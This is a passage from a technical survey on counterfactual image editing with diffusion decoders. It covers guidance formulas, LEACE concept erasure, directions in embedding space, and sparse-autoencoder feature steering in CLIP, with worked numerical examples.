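The condition a^(m) contains the attributes in group m and sets the others to zero. In most experiments, one group held the edited attribute and anything it causes, and the other held attributes that should stay the same.

They measured the result with AUC, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate images with and without an attribute, and reported changes relative to no guidance. For an edit to smiling, semantic abduction with strong ordinary guidance raised the AUC by 12.9 points for smiling and 3.0 for "male". With separate strengths, the AUC rose by 13.1 points for smiling and fell by 1.5 for "male", and the edit was easier to reverse. For an edit to the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the unintended change was 0.6 points with separate strengths and 10.7 with ordinary guidance.

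The formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, which is doubtful for attributes that often occur together. It also needs a condition with a separate block of numbers for each attribute. A CLIP embedding has no such blocks, so one can't apply the method to it directly. One could instead amplify only the effect of the edit:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, h) + ω · (ε_θ(x_t, t, h′) − ε_θ(x_t, t, h))

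If h′ equals h, the second term vanishes and the sampler uses the same ordinary guess as the inversion. The composition would then be preserved as well as it is without guidance. When h′ differs from h, a large ω could still amplify unintended parts of the edit.

### Are diffusion models the wrong tool?

Wu and colleagues object that diffusion models are poorly suited to abduction. They argue that a counterfactual should preserve what is particular to an image, whereas diffusion destroys it with noise and then generates something typical of the new condition. They consider hierarchical variational autoencoders (HVAEs) better at abduction. An HVAE's encoder learns to compress an image into several layers of codes, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them.

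Wu and colleagues' evidence comes from digits whose thickness or brightness a program can change, so the true counterfactual image is known. For edits to thickness, the mean squared error (multiplied by 100) was 7.72 for Diff-SCM, 2.20 for the better of two settings of an HVAE by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, and 0.42 for Wu and colleagues' own method, which also checks counterfactual images during training.

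The argument about noise applies well to CausalDiffAE's random codes, and its digits are cited as an example of lost individuality. The argument applies less well to DDIM inversion, which is deterministic and can preserve nearly every detail of a face, as the diffusion autoencoder showed. The comparison also covers only one diffusion method, Diff-SCM, which missed the requested thickness by 0.70 on average, while the HVAE missed it by 0.31. Some of Diff-SCM's image error therefore comes from failed edits rather than lost detail.

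Later results partly address the objection. On Rasal and colleagues' digits, the same HVAE had a composition error of 0.008 and a reversibility error of 1.62, both lower than for any version of their diffusion method. Its edits succeeded 95.3 percent of the time, less often than those made with guided diffusion. In Xia and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the HVAE changed unintended attributes by 9.0 points, compared with 0.6 for their method. HVAEs therefore still reproduce simple images more faithfully, but recent diffusion methods can edit more reliably and with fewer side effects.

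Neither kind of model is guaranteed to recover the right noise. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adds causal control to a frozen text-to-image model, reports much better reversibility than an earlier diffusion method but calls exact identifiability an open problem. A small example shows why the tests can't establish whether a model has recovered the right noise. Let an attribute a be 0 or 1, and let the noise u come from a standard normal distribution. One model sets x = a + u. Another sets x = u when a = 0 and x = 1 − u when a = 1. Both produce the same distribution of x for each value of a. Given x = 0.3 and a = 0, both infer u = 0.3, but after a changes to 1, the first model predicts 1.3 and the second 0.7. Both models reconstruct and reverse perfectly, and their edits are equally effective. A decoder can therefore pass all three tests while its training determines what counts as "the rest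 of the image".

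## Editing an embedding along a direction or subspace

With the noise code fixed, the picture changes only because h changes to h′. The simplest edits replace some of the numbers in h. Other edits move the whole vector in a direction computed from many images.

### Zeroing and copying numbers

Setting chosen positions to zero means multiplying h, position by position, by a mask M of ones and zeros. A second formula fills the same positions with values from another image's embedding, k:

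h′ = M · h

h′ = M · h + (1 − M) · k

Let h = (3, 0, 2, 1) and k = (1, 4, 5, 2), with a mask that covers the first and third positions. Zeroing the masked positions of h gives (0, 0, 0, 1), and copying their values from k gives (1, 0, 5, 1).

For the dog in clothes, Bordes and colleagues masked the positions most often non-zero among the nearest neighbours, which left only the clothes. For another dog, the same rule removed only the background, and the new pictures showed the dog in front of varied, unnatural scenery. When they instead zeroed the positions least often non-zero, the background stayed and the dog's breed varied slightly. The rule finds whatever the neighbours have in common, so it doesn't identify a fixed set of background positions that works for every photograph. Copying values from another photograph into the masked positions changed the dog's pose as well as the background.

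Zero is a reasonable "off" value for a ResNet-50 embedding because it means that a filter responded nowhere in the image. The last block sets negative values to zero, and the network then averages each filter's values over the image. The values in a CLIP embedding can be positive or negative, so zero has no such meaning, and the average over many images is a more neutral replacement.

A concept can also share its positions in the embedding with other concepts. If glasses added 1 to each of 500 numbers, masking those numbers would erase everything else they encoded. Subtracting a vector with 1 in those positions and 0 elsewhere would remove the glasses and leave the rest.

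### Interpolating between two images

Linear interpolation mixes two embeddings:

h′ = (1 − λ) · h + λ · k

As λ goes from 0 to 1, h′ moves in a straight line from h to k. Bordes and colleagues interpolated this way between a pug and images from ImageNet's espresso class, among others, and RCDM generated pictures with characteristics of both.

A straight line passes through vectors that are too short. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. Ramesh and colleagues therefore rotate from one CLIP embedding to the other, which is called spherical interpolation. If θ is the angle between two vectors of length 1, the formula is

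h′ = (sin((1 − λ)θ) · h + sin(λθ) · k) / sin θ

For the perpendicular vectors, the midpoint is now 0.71h + 0.71k, which has length 1. The paper describes two ways of handling the noise. The first is to interpolate between the two photographs' noise codes as well, so that the sequence starts and ends with the photographs. The second is to use a single random noise code throughout, which gives a different sequence for each code but usually doesn't reproduce the photographs at the ends.

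Interpolation changes everything that differs between the two images, so it says little about any single property.

### Adding a difference

If two photographs differ mainly in one property, the difference between their embeddings can serve as a direction for editing the embedding of a third. Bordes and colleagues tried this with RCDM to replace backgrounds. But two photographs usually differ in many ways, and the edit transfers all of those differences.

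Averaging helps. Let h̄₁ be the average embedding of faces with glasses and h̄₀ the average for faces without. The edit is

h′ = h + δ · (h̄₁ − h̄₀)

where δ sets the size of the step. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of images, so with 100 faces in each group they are about a tenth as large as for a single pair. Systematic differences between the groups, such as age, remain.

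With CLIP, the difference can come from captions instead of labelled photographs. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, unCLIP makes text-guided edits by moving the CLIP embedding. *Scene Graph Conditioning in Latent Diffusion* (2023) states that subtracting CLIP embeddings can remove parts of an image. To make a landscape photograph look wintry, for example, one can subtract the embedding of "a landscape" from that of "a landscape in winter", scale the result to length 1, and rotate the photograph's embedding a little towards it. If the two vectors are perpendicular, rotating a quarter of the way gives 0.92 times the photograph's embedding plus 0.38 times the scaled difference.

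Using the difference between two caption embeddings avoids some of the trouble that Shirahama and colleagues had when they decoded caption embeddings directly, because the subtraction cancels whatever all captions share and photographs lack. The direction from one caption to another may still not match the direction between the corresponding photographs.

Subtracting several concept vectors from an embedding can remove too much, because the vectors may overlap. Those for "cat" and "dog" presumably do, and subtracting both would remove the common part twice. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), which removes concepts from the text embeddings that guide an image generator, instead embeds a phrase that names the concepts together. The same arithmetic applies to image embeddings.

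### Removing a concept

Subtracting a fixed difference shifts every embedding by the same amount, so the embeddings of faces with and without glasses stay as far apart as before. An edit that removes the concept has to depend on how strongly each embedding expresses it.

Let z be 1 for photographs with glasses and −1 for those without. The vector s lists the covariance of each number in h with z, and the matrix S lists the covariances of the numbers in h with one another. *LEACE* (2023) proves that three conditions are equivalent:

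- The two groups have the same average embedding.
- Every entry of s is zero.
- No linear predictor of z has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (a bowl-shaped penalty, such as squared error or cross-entropy).

The third follows from the first. If both groups have the same average embedding, a linear predictor has the same average prediction for both. With a convex loss, always guessing that average does at least as well as the predictor, because the average loss in a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction.

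Of the many edits that make the averages equal, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) has the smallest average squared change. To derive it, we write the edit as h′ = h − A(h − h̄), where h̄ is the overall average and A is an unknown matrix. The covariance of h′ with z is s − As, which must be zero for the averages to be equal, so A must satisfy As = s.

The average squared change is the sum of aᵢᵀSaᵢ over the rows aᵢ of A, where ᵀ marks a transpose. Each row can therefore be solved separately: make aᵢᵀSaᵢ as small as possible while keeping aᵢᵀs = sᵢ. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, aᵢ is a multiple of S⁻¹s, and the constraint fixes the multiple at sᵢ / (sᵀS⁻¹s). Putting the rows together gives

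h′ = h − s (sᵀS⁻¹s)⁻¹ sᵀS⁻¹ (h − h̄)

The last part, sᵀS⁻¹(h − h̄), is the best linear prediction of z from h, measured from its average. The term in brackets, sᵀS⁻¹s, is the variance of that prediction. LEACE thus predicts the concept from the embedding, then subtracts from each number in the embedding the part that is linearly predictable from that estimate.

An embedding of two numbers with mean zero might have S = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and s = (0.8, 0.4). If the groups are of equal size, their averages are (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, −0.4). S⁻¹s is (0.8, 0), so the prediction of z is 0.8 times the first number, and its variance is 0.64. For h = (2, 2), the prediction is 1.6. The formula subtracts 1.6 / 0.64 = 2.5 times s, which is (2, 1), and leaves h′ = (0, 1). It moves both group averages to (0, 0).

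Earlier methods mostly used orthogonal projection, which subtracts the part of h that lies along s:

h′ = h − s (sᵀh) / (sᵀs)

For the same h, this edit subtracts 3 times s and gives (−0.4, 0.8). It also makes the group averages equal, but its average squared change is sᵀSs / sᵀs = 1.12 / 0.8 = 1.4. LEACE always subtracts (h₁, 0.5h₁), where h₁ is the first number in h. Because h₁ has variance 1, the average squared change for LEACE is 1.25. Both edits move h along s, but the distance LEACE moves it depends on the correlations within the embedding.

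In practice one has to estimate s and S from a sample. For a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers, S has 295,296 distinct entries, so the sample has to be large. The group averages will match exactly only on the images used for the estimate.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. For example, one number in h might be 0 for faces without glasses, 1 for faces with light frames and −1 for faces with dark frames, with the two kinds of frames equally common. Each group averages 0, so LEACE doesn't change this number. But its square is 1 for faces with glasses and 0 for faces without them. A diffusion decoder is a nonlinear network, so it may still draw glasses on the right faces, with the right frames.

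*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates can still rank one group above the other when the group averages are equal. Suppose the sum is 0 for every face without glasses, while faces with glasses score 1 in 90 percent of cases and −9 in the rest. Both groups average 0, yet with groups of equal size, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of faces correctly. Training a linear classifier with cross-entropy wouldn't find this cut-off, because no linear predictor beats a constant guess under that loss. Distributional erasure goes further and aims to make the embedding statistically independent of the concept.

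For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, so a 768-number embedding can still vary in 767 directions. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports that removing an unwanted attribute's direction from CLIP face embeddings and retraining a linear classifier closed only 22.6 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy, while training the classifier on counterfactual images closed 70.6 percent. The paper's explanation is that CLIP spreads a concept over redundant directions. But the experiment did not use LEACE, and the direction it removed may differ from s, so part of the linear signal may also have survived.

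Decoding an erased embedding does not always give a neutral result, as an example from text shows. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) edited the gender information in embeddings of short biographies and used a trained inverter to turn the edited embeddings back into text. Annotators then judged whether each text described a man or a woman. After erasure with LEACE, the share of women's biographies that annotators read as male rose from 11 to 66 percent, the share read as female fell from 85 to 26 percent, and only 8 percent were unclear.

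English biographies usually contain "he" or "she", so the inverter will usually have to write one of them. It was first trained on other text, where it may have learned to use male wording more often, so it may not produce each about half the time even though the evaluation set was nearly balanced, with about 52 percent men. The same problem arises when someone removes gender from a portrait's embedding and decodes the result into an image. The decoder will probably draw either a man or a woman, and the picture alone can't show whether that came from leftover information in h′ or from the decoder's training.

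Avitan and colleagues got a clearer result by moving embeddings to the other group instead of erasing the difference. Their method, MiMiC, gives the edited embeddings the average and covariances of the target group. For a single number, the formula is

h′ = h̄₁ + (σ₁ / σ₀) · (h − h̄₀)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations in the source and target groups. After this edit, annotators read 82 percent of the women's biographies as male and 86 percent of the men's as female.

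### Directions from SVD and from labels

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can also find directions, without anyone choosing a concept first. Applied to embeddings with their average subtracted, it finds the same perpendicular directions as principal component analysis, starting with the one along which the embeddings vary most. In the two-number example, the first direction is (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 1.5. It is about 18 degrees from the direction of s, (0.89, 0.45), so moving along it would change the glasses but also other things.

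*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tests SVD on synthetic images of a small square, using an encoder trained to predict the square's brightness and position and the brightness of the background. One direction changed the square's brightness and another the background's, but two others each changed the square's horizontal and vertical position together. If two uncorrelated properties have equal variance, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so SVD can return diagonal directions as readily as horizontal and vertical ones.

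Labels can be used to choose the directions. Let H contain the centred embeddings, one per row, and let Y contain the centred labels, one column per attribute. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of V, that make ‖HV − Y‖² small. DiDAE computes the singular value decomposition HᵀY = UΣWᵀ and sets V = UWᵀ. For a single attribute, V is s scaled to length 1, which is also the direction between the two group averages. This formula maximises the covariance between the positions along V and the labels. It is guaranteed to minimise ‖HV − Y‖² only if the embeddings vary equally in all directions, or if there are as many attributes as numbers in h.

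Representing some content takes several directions, which together span a subspace. If the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, h′ = h − VVᵀ(h − h̄) replaces the component of h in the subspace with the corresponding component of h̄. *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) cites work by Materzynska and colleagues in which a linear projection of CLIP embeddings separated written words from visual content. Such an edit could test how much the word "iPod" on an apple contributes to the image's embedding. Sparse autoencoders provide a much larger set of directions, which need not be perpendicular.

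### How far to move

An embedding's position along a direction v of length 1 is c = vᵀ(h − h̄). An edit that changes this coefficient to c′ is

h′ = h + (c′ − c) · v

Removal sets c′ to 0, reflection sets it to −c, and a third option moves it to the lowest or highest value seen among real images. Suppose real images range from −3 to 4 and we want to reduce the attribute:

| Original coefficient | Removal | Reflection | Lowest observed value |
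|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −3 |

Reflection barely changes the first image and pushes the second beyond anything in the data. In January 2026, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* used reflection to show what a direction means. The October version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, moves to the observed limit instead, on the grounds that any fixed multiple of c is too weak for some images and too strong for others. In its test on faces, removal barely changed the picture and steps of at least five times the original coefficient produced unnatural images, but moving to the limit avoided both problems. Reflection is a step of twice the coefficient, which is larger than removal but smaller than the steps that produced unnatural images, so this test is weaker evidence against it than the table's second row.

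The January version also had a separate step size for explaining a given classifier. That step grew without limit as the direction's effect on the classifier approached zero, but the observed range now caps it.

The effects of reflection and removal also depend on where a coefficient of 0 lies relative to the data. If half of the faces have glasses, with coefficients near 5, and the others are near −5, removal moves a face to 0, halfway between the groups, where there may be no real faces. If only 10 percent have glasses, with coefficients near 9, and the others are near −1, the average is again 0. Removal then moves a face with glasses close to the faces without glasses, but reflection moves it from 9 to −9, far past those faces.

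A single unusual image sets the observed limit, and adding images to the sample can only widen the range. The limit also gives the most extreme version of an attribute, when a typical one might be more informative. One could instead use the 5th or 95th percentile, or the average coefficient of faces without glasses. Setting a value directly also works whatever the original value was. AlterRep, a method for language models described in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), does this by separating the part of a representation that contains a feature from the rest, then setting that part to represent the feature as present or absent.

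### Off-distribution embeddings

An edited vector can be unlike any real embedding even if every number in it is ordinary. In the two-number example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) each contain numbers two standard deviations from the mean. But the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so the second vector is far more unusual. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures this by taking the correlations into account:

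D² = (h − h̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − h̄)

D² is 5.3 for (2, 2) and 16 for (2, −2). If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, the second vector is about 200 times less likely. Comparing D² for h′ with its usual range is a quick check before decoding, although real embeddings may have gaps and curved regions that D² can't detect. DiDAE's limit offers less protection because it keeps one coefficient within the observed range without checking the whole vector.

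If no real image has the embedding (2, −2), the training loss does not specify what the decoder should generate from it. The decoder may combine features in impossible ways. When Bordes and colleagues added slight random noise to embeddings of ImageNet photographs, the resulting pictures were otherwise realistic but included a two-headed dog and a cross between an elephant and a horse. A decoder may also generate a normal picture that does not reflect the unusual part of h′. The photographs that Onoo and colleagues recovered from noisy activations suggest this, although they did not use a diffusion decoder.

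Good-looking output therefore doesn't show that h′ is realistic. In the biography experiment, Avitan and colleagues measured how predictable the texts were to a language model, with lower scores for more predictable text. The inverter's texts were more predictable than the human-written originals, whether or not the embedding had been edited. The originals scored 22.6, reconstructions from unedited embeddings 18.2, and texts from LEACE-edited embeddings 18.8.

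Straight-line edits seem to work better for some kinds of image than for others. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edits to ImageNet photographs often rearranged the whole scene when they should have changed one object. The suggested reason is that aligned portraits form one connected group, while photographs of vehicles form several separate groups, so a straight line may end in a gap between them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by editing along directions computed within a single group, such as side views of one type of vehicle.

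### Entangled edits

In CelebA's photographs, blond hair often appears with heavy make-up and is less common among men. Moving an embedding along a direction computed from the "blond" label can therefore also change gender and make-up.

Suppose, as a simple model, that blond hair adds a vector p to the embedding and being a woman adds a vector q. If 90 percent of blond people and 50 percent of non-blond people are women, the difference between the group averages is p + 0.4q. Adding this difference to an embedding once makes the hair blond and also moves the embedding 40 percent of the way from man to woman. Adding it twice moves the embedding 80 percent of the way.

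Computing the difference separately for women and men, then averaging the two results, gives p alone. This requires gender labels and enough images of blond men, and it removes only correlations with labeled attributes.

Procrustes alignment makes the directions perpendicular, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. If the vectors for two attributes have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, Procrustes turns each one outwards by 15 degrees. The new direction for the first attribute is then 75 degrees from the original vector for the second, so a step of length 1 still moves the embedding 0.26 along that vector, compared with 0.5 before. The new direction is also 15 degrees away from the first attribute's own original vector.

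*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* measures entanglement on CelebA with a separate encoder that scores faces for blondness and maleness. An edit gets 100 if only one attribute changes and 0 if both change equally. DiDAE averaged 61.1, and a diffusion autoencoder with one direction per classifier averaged 20.8. For a single edit, a score of 61 means one attribute changed about 18 percent as much as the other, and a score of 21 means about 46 percent. The improvement is large, but the comparison favours DiDAE, as the paper acknowledges, because the scoring encoder was trained on the same labels that defined DiDAE's directions. The averages include only edits that changed a classifier's decision.

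Removing one concept can weaken another. In the two-number example, let s = (0.8, 0.4) now be for gender, and let the embedding's covariances with blond hair be (0.4, 0.6). After LEACE removes gender, the covariances with blond hair are (0, 0.4), so part of the blond-hair signal is lost too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that also keeps the covariances with a chosen second label unchanged. This extra requirement can increase the average size of the edit but never reduce it.

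One of the biographies shows how entanglement can look in decoded output. It described a male lawyer in Florida who handled "a variety of different issues". When Avitan and colleagues changed the gender in its embedding with a stronger version of MiMiC, the decoded text described a woman who practised family law, including child custody. The embedding may have linked gender with legal specialisms, or the inverter may have added the specialism because it often appeared with "she" in training.

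Make-up that appears after an edit to hair colour has the same two possible sources. A decoder trained on CelebA may add it because most blond faces in that dataset wear make-up, even if h′ differs from h only in hair colour. To tell the sources apart, one could train a second decoder on photographs in which hair colour and make-up are unrelated, and compute the direction from groups matched for make-up. If the make-up disappears, it probably came from the first decoder or the original direction. If it still appears, the encoder probably represents the two attributes in overlapping ways.

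## Editing sparse features and internal components

The editing directions described so far come from labels, captions or the variance of the embeddings. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many thousands of directions from unlabelled embeddings and expresses each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction, together with its weight, is called a feature.

A network may represent more concepts than its embedding has dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as superposition. SAEs therefore learn more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Any one photograph contains only a few of the concepts, so a short list of features may be enough to describe it.

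### How to edit one feature

An SAE computes a list of coefficients z from the embedding h, and then an approximation ĥ from the coefficients:

z = σ(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

Here b is a learned offset, and σ sets most coefficients to zero. Each feature has a row in E, which determines when the feature is active, and a column in D, which determines what it adds to the embedding. We call these the feature's reading and writing directions. Papers on SAEs call E the encoder and D the decoder, but E and D are separate from the vision encoder and the diffusion decoder.

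Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|z_j|. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second favors small and preferably zero coefficients, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions instead keep only the k largest coefficients.

To edit feature j, one changes its coefficient from z_j to z_j′ and adds the difference along its writing direction, d_j:

h′ = h + (z_j′ − z_j) · d_j

This gives the same result as rebuilding the embedding from the edited coefficients and adding back the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. If the error were not added back, leaving every coefficient unchanged would still replace h with ĥ and alter the picture.

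Suppose h = (1.8, 1.5), b is zero, and three features have the writing directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with coefficients 0.5, 0 and 2. The approximation is 0.5 · (1, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6), so the error is (0.1, −0.1). Setting the third coefficient to 0 while keeping the error subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from h and gives (0.6, −0.1). Without the error, the result would be (0.5, 0).

When the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, editing a feature is an ordinary edit along a direction. The SAE supplies the direction and the starting coefficient, but it doesn't prevent off-distribution embeddings or entangled edits.

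### Daujotas's experiments with CLIP

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP ViT-bigG/14 embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers, and the SAE had 163,840 features. About 58,000 of these features were active for at least one photograph. The other 65 percent were "dead", which Daujotas took as a sign that the SAE needed more training data.

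The reconstructions accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the embeddings. Because variance is a squared quantity, the remaining 12 percent corresponds to a typical error about 35 percent (√0.12) as long as the typical distance between an embedding and the average. Pictures decoded from the reconstructions lost some aesthetic quality, so Daujotas added the error back in every edit. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the 88 percent figure means little without the number of features active per image, since an SAE with no limit on that number could copy the embedding almost perfectly.

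The features included golden retrievers, times of day, emotions, image borders and "there being two of something". To see what a feature does, Daujotas raised it in the embedding of a standard template picture and decoded the result with Kandinsky 2.2. A person rated 88 percent of 200 randomly chosen examples of these pictures as clearly showing the intended change. Most of the features that left the template nearly unchanged concerned things like text or fine compression artefacts.

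These edits set each feature to 7.5 times its highest value in the data. The 88 percent figure therefore shows that an exaggerated feature usually produces a recognisable change, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributes to an ordinary photograph. Raising random directions by the same amount would show how often a recognisable change appears without an SAE.

One can also edit several features together:

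h′ = h + Σ_j (z_j′ − z_j) · d_j

Users of Daujotas's demo moved the subject of one photograph into another, changed the number of subjects and altered the time of day. Daujotas reports that hundreds of edits can be stacked while the picture stays coherent, but a commenter found that combining about 15 to 20 features quickly pushed the model "way out of distribution" and spoiled its output. They can both be right, because the total distance the embedding moves depends on the size and direction of the edits as well as their number. A hundred perpendicular edits of length 0.1 move it by 1, while ten perpendicular edits of length 1 move it by about 3.2.

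An image often has many active features for similar concepts. Daujotas could still change the concept by strongly raising one of them. The overlap makes removing a concept harder, because setting one golden-retriever feature to zero may leave other features for the same dog active.

### How many features can be steered?

Steering a model means changing a feature's coefficient to push the output towards a concept. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely this works in the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32, using words rather than pictures. They set one feature to a high value in every part of an image and recorded how this changed the probability CLIP assigned to each word in a 5,000-word vocabulary.

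The steerability score is the squared change in each word's probability, averaged over images and summed over all the words. If steering moves nearly all the probability onto n words in equal shares, the score is about 1/n. A feature counts as steerable if it scores above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten words. Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11 percent) were steerable, and steering about 100 of them moved all the probability to one word. Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of features were steerable, as was a similar proportion of the network's own neurons (the individual numbers in its activations).

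The SAE gives a wider choice of concepts than the neurons do because it has 64 times as many features as there are neurons. Using a quarter of the last layer's features, Joseph and colleagues could steer towards about 550 words, compared with about 50 using a quarter of its neurons. But an individual feature isn't more likely to be useful than a neuron. Those samples contain about 12,300 features and 192 neurons, so there was about one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons.

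The paper acknowledges that the score does not measure whether the words a feature promotes are related. For example, a feature that equally promotes the unrelated words "carrot" and "organization" scores 0.5. A low score may mean that the feature has no effect, that it works only in combination with others, or that the vocabulary lacks a word for it.

Removing features is a milder test, because zero is a normal value for most of them. Joseph and colleagues looked for features that were more active when a photograph had a misleading word written on it, as in the attack that made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Setting 495 of the 49,152 features to zero raised accuracy on three sets of such photographs, from 66 to 72 percent, from 63 to 67 percent, and from 54 to 79 percent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

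In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 features and scored each feature for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they compared the feature's activity across many images with how well CLIP matched those images to each word in a list, and took the score of the best word. For steerability, they set the feature to 50, decoded the result with an unCLIP model built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and compared the picture with the 16 photographs that activated the feature most. They used DINOv2 embeddings for this comparison, rather than comparing the picture with text, because steering sometimes produced pictures they considered too noisy to compare with text.

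They ran a similar test with LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. This test used LLaVA's one-word answer after steering instead of a picture, and compared it with the word that best matched the feature. It builds on *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which showed that editing features in CLIP's vision encoder can steer LLaVA's answers.

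| Features scoring above average on | unCLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Interpretability only | 14.5% | 19.9% |
| Steerability only | 42.8% | 25.0% |
| Neither | 30.8% | 36.3% |

The percentages depend on using the average as the cut-off. For LLaVA, the share of features that did well on both measures rose to 29.1 percent when Kulkarni and colleagues instead used the average steerability of the network's own neurons as the cut-off.

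The interpretability and steerability scores are nearly unrelated, which is a more robust result. With unCLIP, 45 percent of the more interpretable features had above-average steerability, compared with 58 percent of the others. With LLaVA, the figures were 49 and 41 percent. Interpretability is therefore a poor predictor of whether raising a feature will produce its meaning.

Steerability also seems to depend on the model that receives the embedding. Across 1,329 concepts steerable in both systems, the correlation between the unCLIP and LLaVA scores was only 0.06. This may be partly because the two systems use different CLIP models and layers. Still, a feature that has no visible effect on one decoder's images may have a large effect on another model.

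An SAE may also lack the concept one wants to edit. Although Kulkarni and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, it had no feature for 27 percent of the concepts in one ImageNet-based list and 45 percent in another. To fix this, they discard the features with the lowest scores and add new ones trained to match named concepts. With unCLIP this gave cleaner pictures, but the average steerability score rose only from 0.642 to 0.659, or from 0.654 to 0.664 when they started from the embedding of a white image.

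### Images that activate a feature and images it produces

People usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, which show what it responds to. Raising the feature and decoding the edited embedding produces pictures of what the feature adds, as far as the decoder can draw it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* warns that a coherent set of activating images may not establish that the feature influences the model's behaviour. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires that explanations be testable through controlled experiments.

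The images that activate an SAE feature can differ from the images produced by raising it, even when the SAE works perfectly, because the first set depends on the feature's reading direction and the second on its writing direction. Suppose every embedding is a weighted sum of two writing directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To recover the second feature's coefficient without interference from the first, the SAE has to use the reading direction (0, 1.25), whose dot product is 0 with (1, 0) and 1 with (0.6, 0.8). The second feature's activation therefore doesn't depend on the first number in the embedding, but raising the feature changes that number.

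A mismatch can have other causes too. If most photographs of huskies contain snow, the activating images for a husky feature will show snow even when raising the feature adds only the dog. The decoder can also add snow that the embedding doesn't encode, as it can with unedited embeddings. Or a very large coefficient can produce an off-distribution embedding, which leads the decoder to produce a poor image. Repeating the edit with smaller coefficients and a second decoder would help separate these explanations.

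Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied the same problem in two language models. They found that some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both well. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones. One feature responded to the word "primary", but raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Keeping only features with a measurable effect on the output raised the score on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The division may be less sharp in CLIP's final embedding because no later layers process it, but Kulkarni and colleagues' results suggest that the same caution applies to images.

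The activating images can also mislead on their own, because the patches where a feature is most active aren't always the ones that cause the activity. A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a patch's token can carry information about something outside it. Many researchers nevertheless mark the most active patches and assume that they explain the feature. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activity back to the input. In one photograph, a feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activity. When they inspected 100 features in each layer by hand, the share with such a mismatch peaked at about 14 percent, in layer 22.

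To check the tracing, they inserted patches from the photograph into a blank image in order of importance. The feature's activity recovered faster when they ranked patches by traced influence than when they ranked them by where the feature was active.

Images produced by steering a feature can be less informative than images that activate it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, examined features inside Stable Diffusion. The images that activated one feature all had a diagonal composition but no common object. Steering by raising the feature produced grey-beige strokes, while searching for an input that activated it as strongly as possible produced clear diagonal ones. For another feature, the activating images and the search both showed human figures, but steering mostly produced uniform grey-blue pictures. These features belong to the image generator rather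 than to a vision encoder, so the result doesn't show how often steering fails for CLIP.

### Decoding intermediate layers

The same decoders can also generate images from an encoder's intermediate vectors. A transformer passes its vectors through a series of blocks, and each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The total after an early block has the same size and format as the final total, so the decoders can take it as input instead.

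Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, did this with the text encoders of two image generators. They took the residual stream after layer l, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and gave the result to the diffusion model:

image = Diff(LN(h^l))

Layer normalisation (LN) shifts and scales a vector's numbers to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each position. Toker and colleagues found that this step was crucial for coherent images. The step also adds no newly trained component that could introduce new information.

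In one of the generators, the prompt "A cow" gave a correct picture by layer 8 of 24, but "A pink snail and an orange donut" needed all 24. Earlier layers often gave the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared early, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, usually appeared only in the upper layers.

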